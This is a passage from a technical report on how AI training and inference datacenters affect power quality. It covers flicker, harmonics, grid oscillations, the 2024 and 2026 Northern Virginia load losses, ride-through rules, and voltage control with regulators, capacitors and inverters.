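Flicker can bother neighbours even when the voltage stays within its permitted band. If the 5 MW site trains a model, its load might swing between 2.5 and 5 MW, as in Bizo's worst case. Nearly all of that swing is active power, so the voltage-drop formula gives a change of about 1.5% in the voltage at the site. A three-second cycle has one step down and one step up, or 40 steps a minute. At that rate, the usual American flicker standard, IEEE 1453, allows steps of about 1%, a limit based on how people perceive a 120-volt incandescent bulb. The steps would exceed that limit at a house next to the datacenter, but not at one halfway along the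 line, where they would be 0.75%. Gradual ramps would cause less flicker than abrupt steps.

Harmonics are currents or voltages at whole multiples of the grid's 60 Hz, such as 180 or 300 Hz. They arise because rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current, may not draw a perfectly smooth wave. In a datacenter, the sources include server power supplies, backup power systems and variable-speed cooling equipment. Engineers summarize the result as total harmonic distortion (THD). For current it is

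THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + …) / I₁

where I₁ is the 60 Hz current and the other terms are the currents at its multiples. Harmonics heat transformers and cables. Under the standard IEEE 519-2022, the customer must limit distortion of the current and the utility must limit distortion of the voltage. Dhakal and colleagues warn that a single THD figure can hide a strong resonance at one frequency. A training cycle of 0.4 Hz is not a harmonic in this sense, although Choukse and colleagues, among others, use the word for the effects of synchronized computing.

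Oscillations are mainly a danger to the transmission grid. Generators and long lines have natural frequencies, and a load that pushes at one of them can build up a large swing. Choukse and colleagues list three bands that worry utilities:

- Below about 1 Hz, groups of generators in distant regions can swing against each other over long lines.
- From 1 to 2.5 Hz, generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can do so.
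- From about 7 Hz to over 100 Hz, the shafts of turbines can twist back and forth until the metal tires or breaks.

The paper cites an incident in January 2019, when a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation with a source of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. The training job measured in the paper overlaps the lower two frequency bands. The paper also describes 0.2–3 Hz as close to the resonances of turbine shafts, but it lists those resonances at 7 Hz and above, so any risk to shafts would have to come from the faster and probably weaker parts of the swing.

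Some utilities now limit how much a facility's power can vary at different frequencies. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company caps variations at 10 MW for frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz. For faster variations, up to 55 Hz, the cap is 2.5 MW. Both limits are measured in steps of 0.1 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* gives 24.9 MW as the main frequency component of the power swing from 100,000 H100s. By that calculation, roughly 40,000 GPUs running in step would reach the 10 MW limit. A datacenter small enough for a 12.47 kV feeder could not reach that limit, but it could still make its neighbours' lights flicker.

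Datacenter equipment can also oscillate when the computing workload has no periodic pattern. Dominion recorded an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz that lasted nearly two hours and caused visible flicker at three substations. The facility's owner confirmed that the input stages of its backup power units were the source. Mughees and colleagues report that the oscillation began shortly after four nearby hydroelectric units, which had been strengthening the local grid, reduced their output. Smoothing the power draw of AI training would probably not have prevented it.

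In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the transmission grid, issued an alert. The alert named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations. Yet *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* (Marshall, 2026) reported that operators of AI datacenters typically don't have to share data about swings in their power draw.

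### Smoothing the swings at their source

Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. One is their software, Firefly, which monitors each GPU's activity and runs filler work (matrix multiplications) whenever activity drops, to keep power draw up while the GPU waits. Firefly slows training by less than 5%, but it wastes electricity, and checking the GPUs every millisecond occupies many processor cores. A crash in the filler work can also crash the training job.

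GB200 GPUs have a similar function built in. The operator sets a minimum power, limits on how fast power may rise or fall, and a delay before the GPU may power down. In a simulation using the measured training trace, setting the minimum at 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. Power can still vary from 90% to 110% of the rating, a range of 20 MW for a 100 MW job, so such a job could not meet a utility's 10 MW limit on short-term variation.

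The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues call its expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. NVIDIA engineers co-wrote the Choukse paper, and Oracle was explaining why it chose a software method instead, so operating records would be more reliable than either assessment.

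The third remedy is to install energy storage in each rack. The storage charges while the GPUs wait and discharges while they compute. This wastes little energy and does not slow the job, but it costs more to install. Choukse and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Using storage to ramp power gradually at the start and end of a job would require a very large amount of it, so they propose using the GPUs to control those ramps and storage to smooth the regular swings. The *EasyRider* design spreads a sudden drop in a rack's power draw over thirty seconds or more.

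The best evidence from a large site supports smoothing power draw with software. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150 MW Meta datacenter with about 83,000 GB200s, where a filler program draws up to 800 W per GPU and backs off when it detects competing work. On a cluster the size of the whole region, the program completely removed the power pulses from training and slowed applications by less than 3%. The engineers considered running it only when needed, but their power monitoring was too slow to catch the dips, so they left it on all the time.

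Filling the dips in power draw also raises the average load. On a feeder, this reduces flicker but somewhat lowers the average voltage, which a voltage regulator can correct.

### What a controller acting once a second can do

A controller that measures voltage and adjusts computing once a second can handle changes in load or solar output that take a minute, because a one-second delay hardly matters on that timescale. But when the load rises and falls with a 2.5-second training cycle, the same delay is 40% of the cycle. By the time the correction arrives, the load has nearly swung the other way, so the correction mostly adds to the swing.

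Fast swings can also mislead such a controller. If the voltage varies at 0.9 Hz and the controller samples it once a second, the readings trace a slow wave with a period of ten seconds. The controller would then try to correct a drift that doesn't exist. Averaging the voltage between readings reduces this error but also hides the flicker from the controller. Averaging can hide swings in GPU power in the same way. The logs in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) record GPU power as one-second averages, so a job that cycles exactly once a second would look constant.

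The controller is too slow to correct harmonics, which repeat within each cycle of the supply. It could change their size by changing the load, but it could not reshape the wave. For flicker and oscillations, it could make the next swings smaller by lowering the GPUs' maximum power or raising the minimum power that a faster smoothing system maintains. Runtime coordination at this speed can therefore remedy slow voltage violations, but training sites also need fast hardware or software to do the smoothing.

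### The dispute over household power quality

Bloomberg's 2024 analysis of Whisker Labs' home sensors started a public argument about datacenters and harmonics. It found that badly affected homes were concentrated within 20 miles of datacenters. Data Center Dynamics reported that it also found more than three-quarters of highly distorted readings within 50 miles of large datacenter activity. CleanTechnica reported that more than a third of the sensors in the Chicago area showed high average distortion over nine months. The distances mean little without the share of all sensors within the same radius, because datacenters and homes both cluster around cities.

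Utilities disputed the analysis, saying their own measurements were within industry standards, heise online reported. Dominion pointed out that most new datacenters in Virginia need their own substation and transformer, which separates them from nearby distribution circuits. That is a fair reply for large campuses, but it doesn't apply to small sites that share a feeder. Both sets of measurements may be right, because Whisker Labs measures inside homes, where neighbours' appliances and local wiring add to the distortion, while a utility may measure further upstream.

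The argument continued in Illinois, where Whisker Labs said that 40% of homes in the area it surveyed had distorted power. The Chicago utility ComEd replied that the company's metrics were neither industry standard nor substantiated, according to Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste*. Whisker Labs has a commercial interest because it announced harmonic measurement as a new feature of its sensors in November 2024 (Whisker Labs, 2024). Its chief executive, Bob Marshall, spoke of billions of dollars in accumulating losses in Bloomberg's *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* (2024), but the same article noted that tying particular appliance failures to harmonics would be nearly impossible.

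*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) uses Whisker Labs data from 72 utilities to compare how power quality changed around the release of large AI models in areas with and without datacenters linked to those models. Power quality worsened near the linked datacenters by the equivalent of half an outage to one extra outage a year. The effect reversed at datacenters with their own generation.

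This is stronger evidence than a map, because permanent differences between areas cancel out. But a model's release date only roughly indicates when a datacenter's load changes, and the researchers had verified training information for only four models. Utility territories are also too large to show how a disturbance reached a home. The outage figure comes from a general index of power quality, so it does not settle the argument about harmonics.

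Even if a link between datacenters and harmonics were proven, the source would more probably be power supplies, backup systems and cooling drives, which ordinary datacenters also have, than the power swings of AI training. A utility could test the link directly by recording the waveform at a datacenter's connection and in homes on the same and neighbouring feeders while the datacenter changes its load.

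## Voltage dips that make many datacenters disconnect at once

The largest sudden changes in datacenter load have come from backup power systems rather than from computing. A short circuit on one transmission line can make the voltage dip across a region for a fraction of a second, and datacenters there may switch to backup power. On July 22, 2026, datacenters in Northern Virginia disconnected about 3.8 GW of load from the grid in this way. That is more than fifty times the swing calculated for 100,000 GPUs running in step.

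The Virginia and Texas events began with faults on the transmission grid, and the published measurements also come from the transmission grid. Those measurements provide little information about voltage on distribution feeders, although a datacenter on a feeder can experience the same dip.

### From a short circuit to a lost load

When a transmission line short-circuits, a very large current flows into the fault. The voltage collapses near the fault and sags for many miles around, and transformers pass the dip on to lower-voltage feeders. Relays detect the fault and open the circuit breakers at both ends of the line, usually within a few cycles of the 60 Hz supply, and the voltage then recovers.

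Many faults clear by themselves, so the breakers automatically close again to test the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. One broken part can therefore cause several dips within a minute or two.

Servers can't survive the deeper dips unaided. The ITIC curve expects equipment to withstand a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds, and a dip to 0.70 pu for half a second. Datacenters therefore install uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which carry the load until the grid recovers or a generator starts. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes how the main designs respond:

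- A battery UPS takes over during the dip and returns the load to the grid once the voltage is normal. Some datacenters use central units of 2 to 5 MW, others small units of 3 to 4 kW in each rack.
- A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to drive a generator while a diesel engine starts. Someone typically has to switch the load back to the grid by hand.
- A counting scheme, which can run on either kind of battery system, adds up the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it.

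When many sites disconnect at once, power plants briefly generate more than customers use. The generators speed up, and the grid's frequency rises above 60 Hz. Voltage rises too. Active power has little direct effect on voltage at this level, but a line's reactance consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. Lightly loaded lines therefore consume much less reactive power, while capacitor banks keep supplying at least as much as before. The high voltage can then make more sites disconnect.

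### Northern Virginia in 2024 and 2025

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The breakers at the line's two ends reclosed at different moments, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. NERC found that each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage in the affected area to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu. The line's protection worked correctly. The customers' own equipment, not the utility, disconnected about 1,500 MW of datacenter load.

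Most of the lost load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. That pattern fits the counting schemes, which NERC blames for most of the loss. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 1.07 pu, neither of which endangered the grid. Operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down.

*Fault Response and Protection System Impacts of Large Electronic Loads* helps explain why so many sites disconnected at once. It was written by Ross, Ridenour and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Dominion and ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. In Virginia, they write, a handful of companies built datacenters close together with nearly identical equipment and settings, so one disturbance produced the same response at many of them. Dominion and the datacenter owners had known little about how each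 other's equipment worked. After the event they exchanged information, and the owners changed some protection settings.

Another loss of about 1,500 MW followed on February 17, 2025, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* on PJM Inside Lines, PJM's news site. PJM operates the transmission grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia.

### The 3.8 GW loss of July 22, 2026

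The 2026 event began when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230 kV line. According to preliminary findings in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), badly tightened bolts had apparently made the sleeve overheat. The protection again worked as designed and cleared each fault in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Counting the automatic reclosing attempts, the line faulted six times in 81 seconds, almost the same pattern as two years earlier.

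According to Dominion's timeline, the first fault occurred at 07:56:09, and the grid lost 2,970 MW of load at 07:56:33, after the fourth dip. A second wave of 1,099 MW followed. Dominion estimates that load in its area fell by 3,869 MW, or 22%, and PJM estimates that its total load fell by 3,779 MW. Both estimates are lower than the 4,069 MW sum of the two waves. Some load may have returned between the waves, or the figures may come from different meters.

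PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. This is plausible, but PJM and Dominion report different times. Dominion's timeline puts the second wave at 07:57:40, ten seconds after the last reclosing attempt, so another voltage dip could have caused it. PJM's readings show that almost all of the loss had occurred by 07:56:45. Until the companies reconcile their records, it isn't clear how much of the second wave was a response to high voltage.

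Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Voltage peaked at 244 kV, or 1.06 pu, on PJM's chart of six 230 kV substations, though it may have gone higher closer to the datacenters. One nearby power plant absorbed 266 Mvar of reactive power. Capacitor banks switched off, and two reactors, which absorb reactive power, came on about three and four minutes after the first fault. PJM brought the imbalance between generation and load back within its limit in nine minutes, and NERC's standard allows 30. The datacenters returned to the grid within half an hour.

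The changes owners made after 2024 had evidently not reached enough sites or gone far enough. Ross and colleagues report Dominion's suggestion that counting schemes ignore any dip shorter than about 80 to 120 milliseconds. At that setting, none of the dips in 2024 or 2026 would have counted.

### The Texas events involved crypto mines

Texas has had similar losses, but it is unclear whether datacenters were involved. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) refers to many events since October 2022 in which "Large Computational Loads" dropped off during ordinary voltage disturbances. That category covers both datacenters and cryptocurrency mines. Ross and colleagues, two of whom work at ERCOT, write that the many events in the past few years involved crypto mines.

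Crypto mines use different equipment from AI datacenters. Mining machines usually have single-phase power supplies that try to hold their power constant, so they draw more current when the voltage falls. During one fault, the current on the worst-affected phase rose to over 160% of its earlier level. ERCOT worries that such spikes could deepen a dip or make the line's protection operate incorrectly. NERC (2026) has separately reviewed how crypto mines respond to voltage dips. These events show that large electronic loads can disconnect suddenly, but they aren't evidence of how Texas's AI datacenters behave.

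### What a ride-through curve requires

A ride-through curve sets the shortest time for which a site must stay connected at each voltage. The deeper the dip, the sooner the site may leave. The Texas rule and PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, have almost the same curve:

| Voltage where the site connects | Texas rule | PJM draft |
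|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 pu | May disconnect | May disconnect |
| 1.10–1.20 pu | 1 second | 1 second |
| 0.90–1.10 pu | Stay on continuously | Stay on continuously |
| 0.80–0.90 pu | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.50–0.80 pu | 0.5 second | 0.5 second |
| 0.35–0.50 pu | 0.25 second | 0.25 second |
| Below 0.35 pu | 0.15 second | 0.25 second |

The continuous range is twice as wide as the usual band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu. At 1.07 pu, the peak voltage in 2024, a feeder would have a voltage violation, but these rules would require a datacenter to stay on. Both sets of rules also require sites to stay on continuously between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. The Virginia events moved the frequency by less than 0.1 Hz.

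The PJM draft lets a site draw less power during a dip. Between 0.50 and 0.90 pu, the site may cut its power in proportion to the fall in voltage. Below 0.50 pu, it may cut as much as it needs to. Once the voltage is back between 0.90 and 1.10 pu, the site has two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier power. A battery UPS that takes over during a deep dip and promptly returns the load to the grid could therefore comply, but a rotary UPS that has to be switched back by hand could not meet the two-second limit.

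Each of the six dips in 2024 was well within both curves. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds. Even in the deepest dips, the Texas rule requires sites to stay connected for 150 milliseconds and the PJM draft for 250. But a curve that considers one dip at a time might not have kept the sites connected, because their equipment counted the dips and disconnected after a certain number. PJM's draft bans disconnection based only on the number of dips, except for equipment that cannot comply. That equipment must still withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds, just enough for the sequences of 2024 and 2026.

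*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares this with the rules of two utilities in PJM's area. Dominion requires the largest sites to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, while AEP requires only two consecutive voltage excursions. A site that met only AEP's minimum could have disconnected at the third dip in either Virginia event.

### The rules and their status

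NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, on May 4, 2026. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), sets out seven actions for the companies that plan and run the transmission grid. For example, these companies should collect each site's UPS and protection settings and work out which faults could make sites disconnect. New sites should undergo tests at 10% above and below normal voltage where possible, and a crypto mine that converts to AI training should trigger a new review. The companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions, and the alert places no duties on datacenters.

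On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the proposed standards had passed their final ballot. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC had earlier proposed registering sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or more. NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

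This first set covers connection requirements and the data planners need for their simulations. It contains no minimum ride-through curve, but PJM Inside Lines reports that NERC's standards should include one in 2027.

PJM has moved sooner, asking FERC on November 16 to approve ride-through requirements for new and existing sites of 50 MW or more (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). The requirements would take effect on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. The September draft applied only to sites connected at 100 kV or above, but PJM's summary of the November filing gives only a size threshold. In the June order that prompted the filing, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as 50 MW or more connected above 69 kV.

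PJM argues that its requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if datacenters had followed them. That is credible because the dips were short, provided the final rule keeps the draft's limits on counting schemes and the equipment can comply.

The Texas rule has been in force since August 1, 2026. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), it covers sites of at least 75 MW where computing makes up half or more of the demand. It applies regardless of the voltage at which a site connects. Sites are exempt if they were running by November 14, 2025, or had signed and funded their connection agreements by then and met some further conditions. A major modification ends the exemption. ERCOT may also ask exempt sites to curtail their use at times if they can't meet the requirements, according to its *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). The Texas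 rule therefore exempts much of the existing fleet, whereas PJM's would require existing sites to change.

Industry groups objected that suitable technology might not be available and that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers. One group proposed replacing "requirements" with "guidance". E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported that the dispute could go to court.

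| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Minimum size | Minimum connection voltage | Sets a ride-through curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC Level 3 alert | Issued May 4; actions are voluntary | None for the actions | None for the actions | No |
| First NERC standards | Proposal before FERC | 50 MW | 100 kV | No; expected in 2027 |
| PJM requirements | Proposal before FERC | 50 MW | 100 kV in the September draft | Yes |
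| Texas rule | In force since August 1 | 75 MW | None in the definition | Yes |

### Datacenters on feeders fall outside the rules

A datacenter that shares a feeder with homes and shops falls below every mandatory threshold in the table, because feeders operate far below 100 kV and can't carry enough power for a 50 MW site. The planned inference sites of 5 to 20 MW near substations would also be exempt, even if one company ran dozens of them with identical settings.

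Larger sites that connect at distribution substations are harder to classify under these rules. A 60 MW datacenter that takes medium-voltage power through several dedicated feeders meets the size thresholds in the NERC and PJM rules but connects below 100 kV. An 80 MW site connected in the same way could come under the Texas rule, whose definition has no voltage threshold. Which rules apply may depend largely on who owns the step-down transformers. If the datacenter owns them, it connects at transmission voltage, but if the utility owns them, the same building may connect at 34.5 kV.

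The thresholds make sense for protecting the transmission grid, where one 10 MW site hardly matters. But a dip on a 230 kV line also reaches feeders, where the loss of 5 or 10 MW can cause an overvoltage by itself. The local utility would have to write ride-through terms into the connection agreements for these sites. The combined loss of many small sites could also matter to the transmission grid, though no single fault would affect more than a fraction of them.

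### Research on keeping sites connected

One line of research tries to support the voltage during the dip, so that fewer sites reach the point of disconnecting. Lu and Weng (2026), in *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control*, simulate static synchronous compensators, the fast devices that supply or absorb reactive power. Conventional controllers try to minimize the squared voltage error, so they treat a dip the same whether it has lasted five milliseconds or fifty. Lu and Weng instead use the penalty

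ℓ = ε · (|v − 1| / r(τ))⁴

Here v is the voltage in per unit (pu), τ is how long the dip has lasted, and r(τ) is the deviation that the site can tolerate for that long. The constant ε is the penalty when the deviation reaches r(τ). If the voltage is 0.15 pu too low, the penalty is 6% of ε when the site can tolerate a deviation of 0.30 pu, and 32% of ε when the tolerance has shrunk to 0.20 pu. The controller therefore gives more support to sites that are close to disconnecting.

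They tested the new controller on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model of a transmission grid, with two datacenters and two compensators at random locations. In each of 100 trials, a fault lasted 100 milliseconds, and the controller acted every millisecond. On average, 13% of the datacenters disconnected with the new controller, compared with 24% with the best alternative and 45% with the conventional squared-error method. Without support, all of them disconnected. The new controller used about a third more reactive power than the best alternative.

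These results are better evidence of how to share out limited support than of how many disconnections it would prevent in practice. The researchers assumed that sites would disconnect after only 10 to 40 milliseconds outside their voltage limits, but a site that met the Texas curve would have ridden through the 100-millisecond fault unaided. Each trial also had only one fault, so the trials could not test the counting schemes that caused most of the 2024 loss. The researchers scaled the commands afterwards to fit a cap on total reactive power, which a live controller couldn't do without knowing the whole event in advance.

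Ross and colleagues examined what the datacenter itself should do during a fault. They simulated a 39-bus transmission system in fine detail and compared four responses from a datacenter's UPS: disconnecting, holding its power constant, briefly drawing no power, and staying connected while supplying reactive power.

When the datacenter held its power constant near generators that connect through inverters, as wind and solar plants do, its current rose to about 1.5 times normal as the voltage fell. The generators fell out of sync with the grid and couldn't recover during the fault. When the datacenter paused instead, they recovered during the fault, and when it supplied reactive power, they stayed in sync throughout. Elsewhere in the model, where conventional generators dominated, the datacenter's response made little difference to the fault currents. A rule that only required sites to stay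 connected could therefore make some dips worse. The Texas and PJM rules reduce this danger by letting sites cut their power in deep dips, and the PJM draft also caps the current at 150% of its normal maximum.

The pause has to fit the timing of the line's breakers. If many datacenters are ramping back up when a breaker closes onto the fault again, the second dip may be worse and make them disconnect. Ross and colleagues estimate that sites can restart before the first reclosing attempt only if the breaker waits at least about half a second. In the 2024 event, the breaker waited 0.49 seconds after the first fault cleared, which would have left almost no margin. The PJM draft allows two seconds for recovery, so a compliant site could still be ramping up when the next dip came.

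### Why a command from the grid operator would come too late

Each dip in the 2024 and 2026 events ended in less than a tenth of a second. A controller that reads the voltage once a second could easily miss such a dip, and by the next reading the UPS would already have acted. Cutting the computing load faster would not help much, because the current flowing into the fault causes the dip.

Counting schemes act more slowly, but still too fast for a person to intervene. In 2024, most of the load disconnected 16 seconds after the first fault, and in 2026 the first wave disconnected after 24 seconds. In that time, an operator would have had to recognize the pattern and tell dozens of sites to ignore it. Owners can get the same result by changing the settings in advance.

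Operators have more time to coordinate when the load comes back. If 3.8 GW returned evenly over half an hour, the grid would have to supply about 130 MW more each minute. If it all returned at once, the operator would face a sudden shortage of generation as large as the earlier surplus. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers limit how fast those customers reconnect, and Egan and Choi write that PJM plans to develop such limits in the first quarter of 2027.

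## Voltage control with utility equipment and batteries

Utilities and datacenter owners can hold feeder voltage steady without changing the datacenter's computing. The main devices are voltage regulators, capacitor banks, batteries and static synchronous compensators (STATCOMs). A utility can also rebuild the lines. These options differ most in speed, and faster control by the datacenter is most useful where the equipment on the feeder is slow.

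| Means | What it changes | Response time | What wears out or runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulator | Voltage beyond the device, in 0.625% steps | Half a minute to several minutes | Tap contacts; the 10% range |
| Switched capacitor bank | Reactive power, all or nothing | Seconds to minutes, depending on the control | Switches |
| STATCOM | Reactive power, smoothly in either direction | Hundredths of a second | Current rating |
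| Battery with inverter | Active and reactive power | About 50 milliseconds for some types | Current rating; stored energy |
| Dedicated feeder or substation | Which customers share wires with the site | None once built | Capacity |
| Thicker wires or a higher line voltage | Voltage lost per megawatt | None once built | Capacity |

### How long regulators wait

A regulator moves its tap only after the voltage has spent long enough outside a small band around a target. *Bulletin 169-27*, a 1973 guide from the US Rural Electrification Administration, recommends a target of 122 volts on a 120-volt scale and a band of 1 volt either way. It recommends a delay of 30 to 40 seconds for a substation regulator, or up to 60 if the regulator operates too often, and longer delays for regulators further along the line so that the substation can correct a shared problem first. The more recent *Physical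 Effects of Distributed PV Generation on California's Distribution System* (2015), a simulation study of solar power, also gives a typical lag of about 30 seconds.

If a regulator waits 30 seconds before every step, the eight steps in the worked example take four minutes. Many controls wait that long only before the first step and make the rest a few seconds apart.

The timer adds up the seconds outside the band and subtracts the seconds inside it. Suppose a training job pushes the voltage out of the band for 1.5 seconds of every 2.5-second cycle. The timer gains half a second per cycle and reaches 30 seconds after two and a half minutes. The regulator then moves one step, which shifts the average voltage but leaves the swing as large as before.

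### How quickly regulators wear out

Researchers also argue that tap changers would wear out if they followed AI loads. Mao and colleagues put the safe limit at around 20 operations a day, but their source is a maintenance company's web page, and other figures vary widely. REA expected 100 to 200 tap changes a day under typical conditions, and expected maintenance to become more frequent only well above 200.

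In recent simulations, regulators operated less often than that. In the California study, substation tap changers operated about 20 times a day. *Feeder Voltage Regulation with High-Penetration PV Using Advanced Inverters* (Palmintier, Giraldez and colleagues, 2016) modelled a Duke Energy feeder in North Carolina with a 5 MW solar plant. The substation tap changer operated about 14 times a day, and each of the six line regulators about 9 times.

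The ratings differ even more. GE Vernova advertises up to 2 million operations over up to 20 years for its pole-mounted regulator, or about 273 a day. Palmintier and colleagues give a typical rating of only "multiple tens of thousands of operations". At the lower rating, 20 operations a day is a sensible limit for an old tap changer, though it is far below what a new regulator can do.

A datacenter could increase tap changer wear in two ways. First, a fluctuating load causes more tap changes. In *Substation Voltage Regulator*, a thread on an engineering forum, an anonymous engineer reports 1,000 to 3,000 operations a year on ordinary tap changers, but 10,000 to 12,000 on those feeding lumber mills. These figures are one person's recollection, but an increase is plausible. Second, a large load raises the current, and *Physical Effects of Distributed PV Generation on California's Distribution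 System* notes that each tap change does less damage at lower current.

Even so, wear is a weak argument for faster control of slow voltage changes, because a load that follows the time of day needs perhaps a few dozen tap changes a day. No utility would set a regulator to react fast enough to follow training swings. One step up and one down in every 2.5-second cycle would come to about 69,000 operations a day, and a regulator rated for 2 million would reach its limit in a month.

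Regulators are fairly cheap. The Rural Utilities Service's *The Application of Capacitors on Rural Electric Systems*, a 2018 bulletin from REA's successor agency, prices a three-phase set at $40,600, though prices have probably risen since. The bulletin advises against installing more than two line regulators in series beyond the substation. If a fault near the end of the line cuts off the load while all the regulators are boosting voltage, the voltage can rise enough to damage customers' equipment. A datacenter creates the same danger when it switches to backup power.

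### Capacitor banks and coordinated control

Capacitors cost less per volt but give cruder control. The Rural Utilities Service estimates that a 600 kvar bank costs about $10,000, including labour and a control, and that the switching equipment costs $2,000 to $5,000 per bank. It expects such a bank to raise the voltage by about 4 volts on the 120-volt scale, or 3.3%, depending on its location. On the worked example's line, the rise would be only about 0.7%. A 12.47 kV line would have to be roughly 14 miles long, more than four times the length of the example's line, to give the full 4 volts.

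A capacitor also helps least when the voltage is lowest, because its output falls with the square of the voltage. At 0.90 pu, a 600 kvar bank supplies 486 kvar.

Utilities can control voltage better with the same devices by coordinating them. Palmintier and colleagues simulated a central controller that chose settings for the tap changer, regulators and capacitors every ten minutes. It cut the share of customer-minutes with voltage outside the desired range from 1.47% to 0.02%. Tap changes at the substation fell from 5,043 to 2,869 a year, and operations of the six line regulators fell from 19,160 to 2,943. Capacitor operations rose from 125 to 1,863 a year.

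The researchers simulated 40 days and scaled the results up to a year. Most of the remaining voltage violations occurred on days when solar output changed quickly, because the settings stayed fixed between the ten-minute updates. A datacenter that ramps by several megawatts within a minute would probably cause the same problem.

### How an inverter supports voltage without delivering energy

An inverter turns direct current from a battery or solar panel into alternating current, and its electronics control when the current peaks in each cycle. If the current is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the voltage, energy flows out for a quarter of a cycle and back during the next. The inverter then delivers no net energy, but it supplies reactive power that would otherwise travel down the line, which reduces the X·Q term in the voltage-drop formula. A STATCOM supplies reactive power in the same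 way without a battery.

On the example line, each Mvar supplied at the datacenter raises the voltage there by 1.2%. The site's own reactive demand of 1.64 Mvar accounts for 2 points of its 5% voltage drop. To cancel the other 3 points, which come from active power, the inverter must supply a further

Q = P · R / X = 5 × 0.92 / 1.9 = 2.4 Mvar

This works less well on a resistive line. If the resistance were twice the reactance, the same 5 MW would need 10 Mvar. The line would then carry more than twice the current needed for the 5 MW alone, and its heat losses would be five times as high. Palmintier and colleagues also found that managing voltage with reactive power tended to raise losses somewhat.

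The inverter's rating sets another limit. If it can handle an apparent power of s, its active power p and reactive power q must satisfy

p² + q² ≤ s²

A 5 MVA inverter that delivers 4 MW can still supply 3 Mvar. At 4.9 MW it can supply 1 Mvar, and at 5 MW it can supply none. A solar inverter can therefore supply the least reactive power on the sunniest afternoons, unless its owner bought an inverter larger than the panels need.

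The best way to split a battery inverter's rating between active and reactive power depends on the line. On the example line, 1 MVA of purely reactive output raises the voltage by 1.22%, 1 MVA of purely active output raises it by 0.59%, and the best mix raises it by 1.36%. Reactive power alone therefore provides 90% of the largest possible voltage rise, and it uses little of the battery's charge.

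It does use some. Mao and colleagues calculate the average loss in the electronics as

loss = (1 − η⁺η⁻) / (π η⁺) · |q|

where η⁺ and η⁻ are the discharging and charging efficiencies. If both are 95%, supplying 1.5 Mvar drains the battery by about 49 kW. A 200 kWh battery could keep that up for four hours, but if it delivered 1.5 MW of active power it would be empty in about eight minutes.

### Why ordinary droop control lags behind training loads

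Many inverters use droop control, which changes power in proportion to the measured voltage error. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* tests a version that adjusts reactive power once a second, with a fixed target of 1.00 pu. When a training job jumps from low to high power, the controller reacts only after the voltage has fallen. By the time it has corrected the error, the job may have dropped back to low power.

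The study proposes two voltage targets instead of one. For the 2.5 MW training swing on the example line, which moves the voltage by 1.5%, the controller would aim for 1.0075 pu while power is low and 0.9925 pu while it is high. Each jump then takes the voltage roughly from one target to the other, so little correction is needed, and the largest deviation from 1.00 pu is half as big as with a single target. The controller estimates both targets from the last two minutes of voltage readings and needs no signal from the datacenter.

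In simulation, the two-target method kept the voltage within 5% of nominal and used far less reactive power. Ordinary droop control kept hitting its limit on how fast it could change, and it allowed frequent violations with two datacenters on the feeder. But the two-target method only centres the voltage swing and doesn't shrink it. The voltage still steps by 1.5%, so the neighbours' lights would flicker as before.

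### Batteries beside three datacenters

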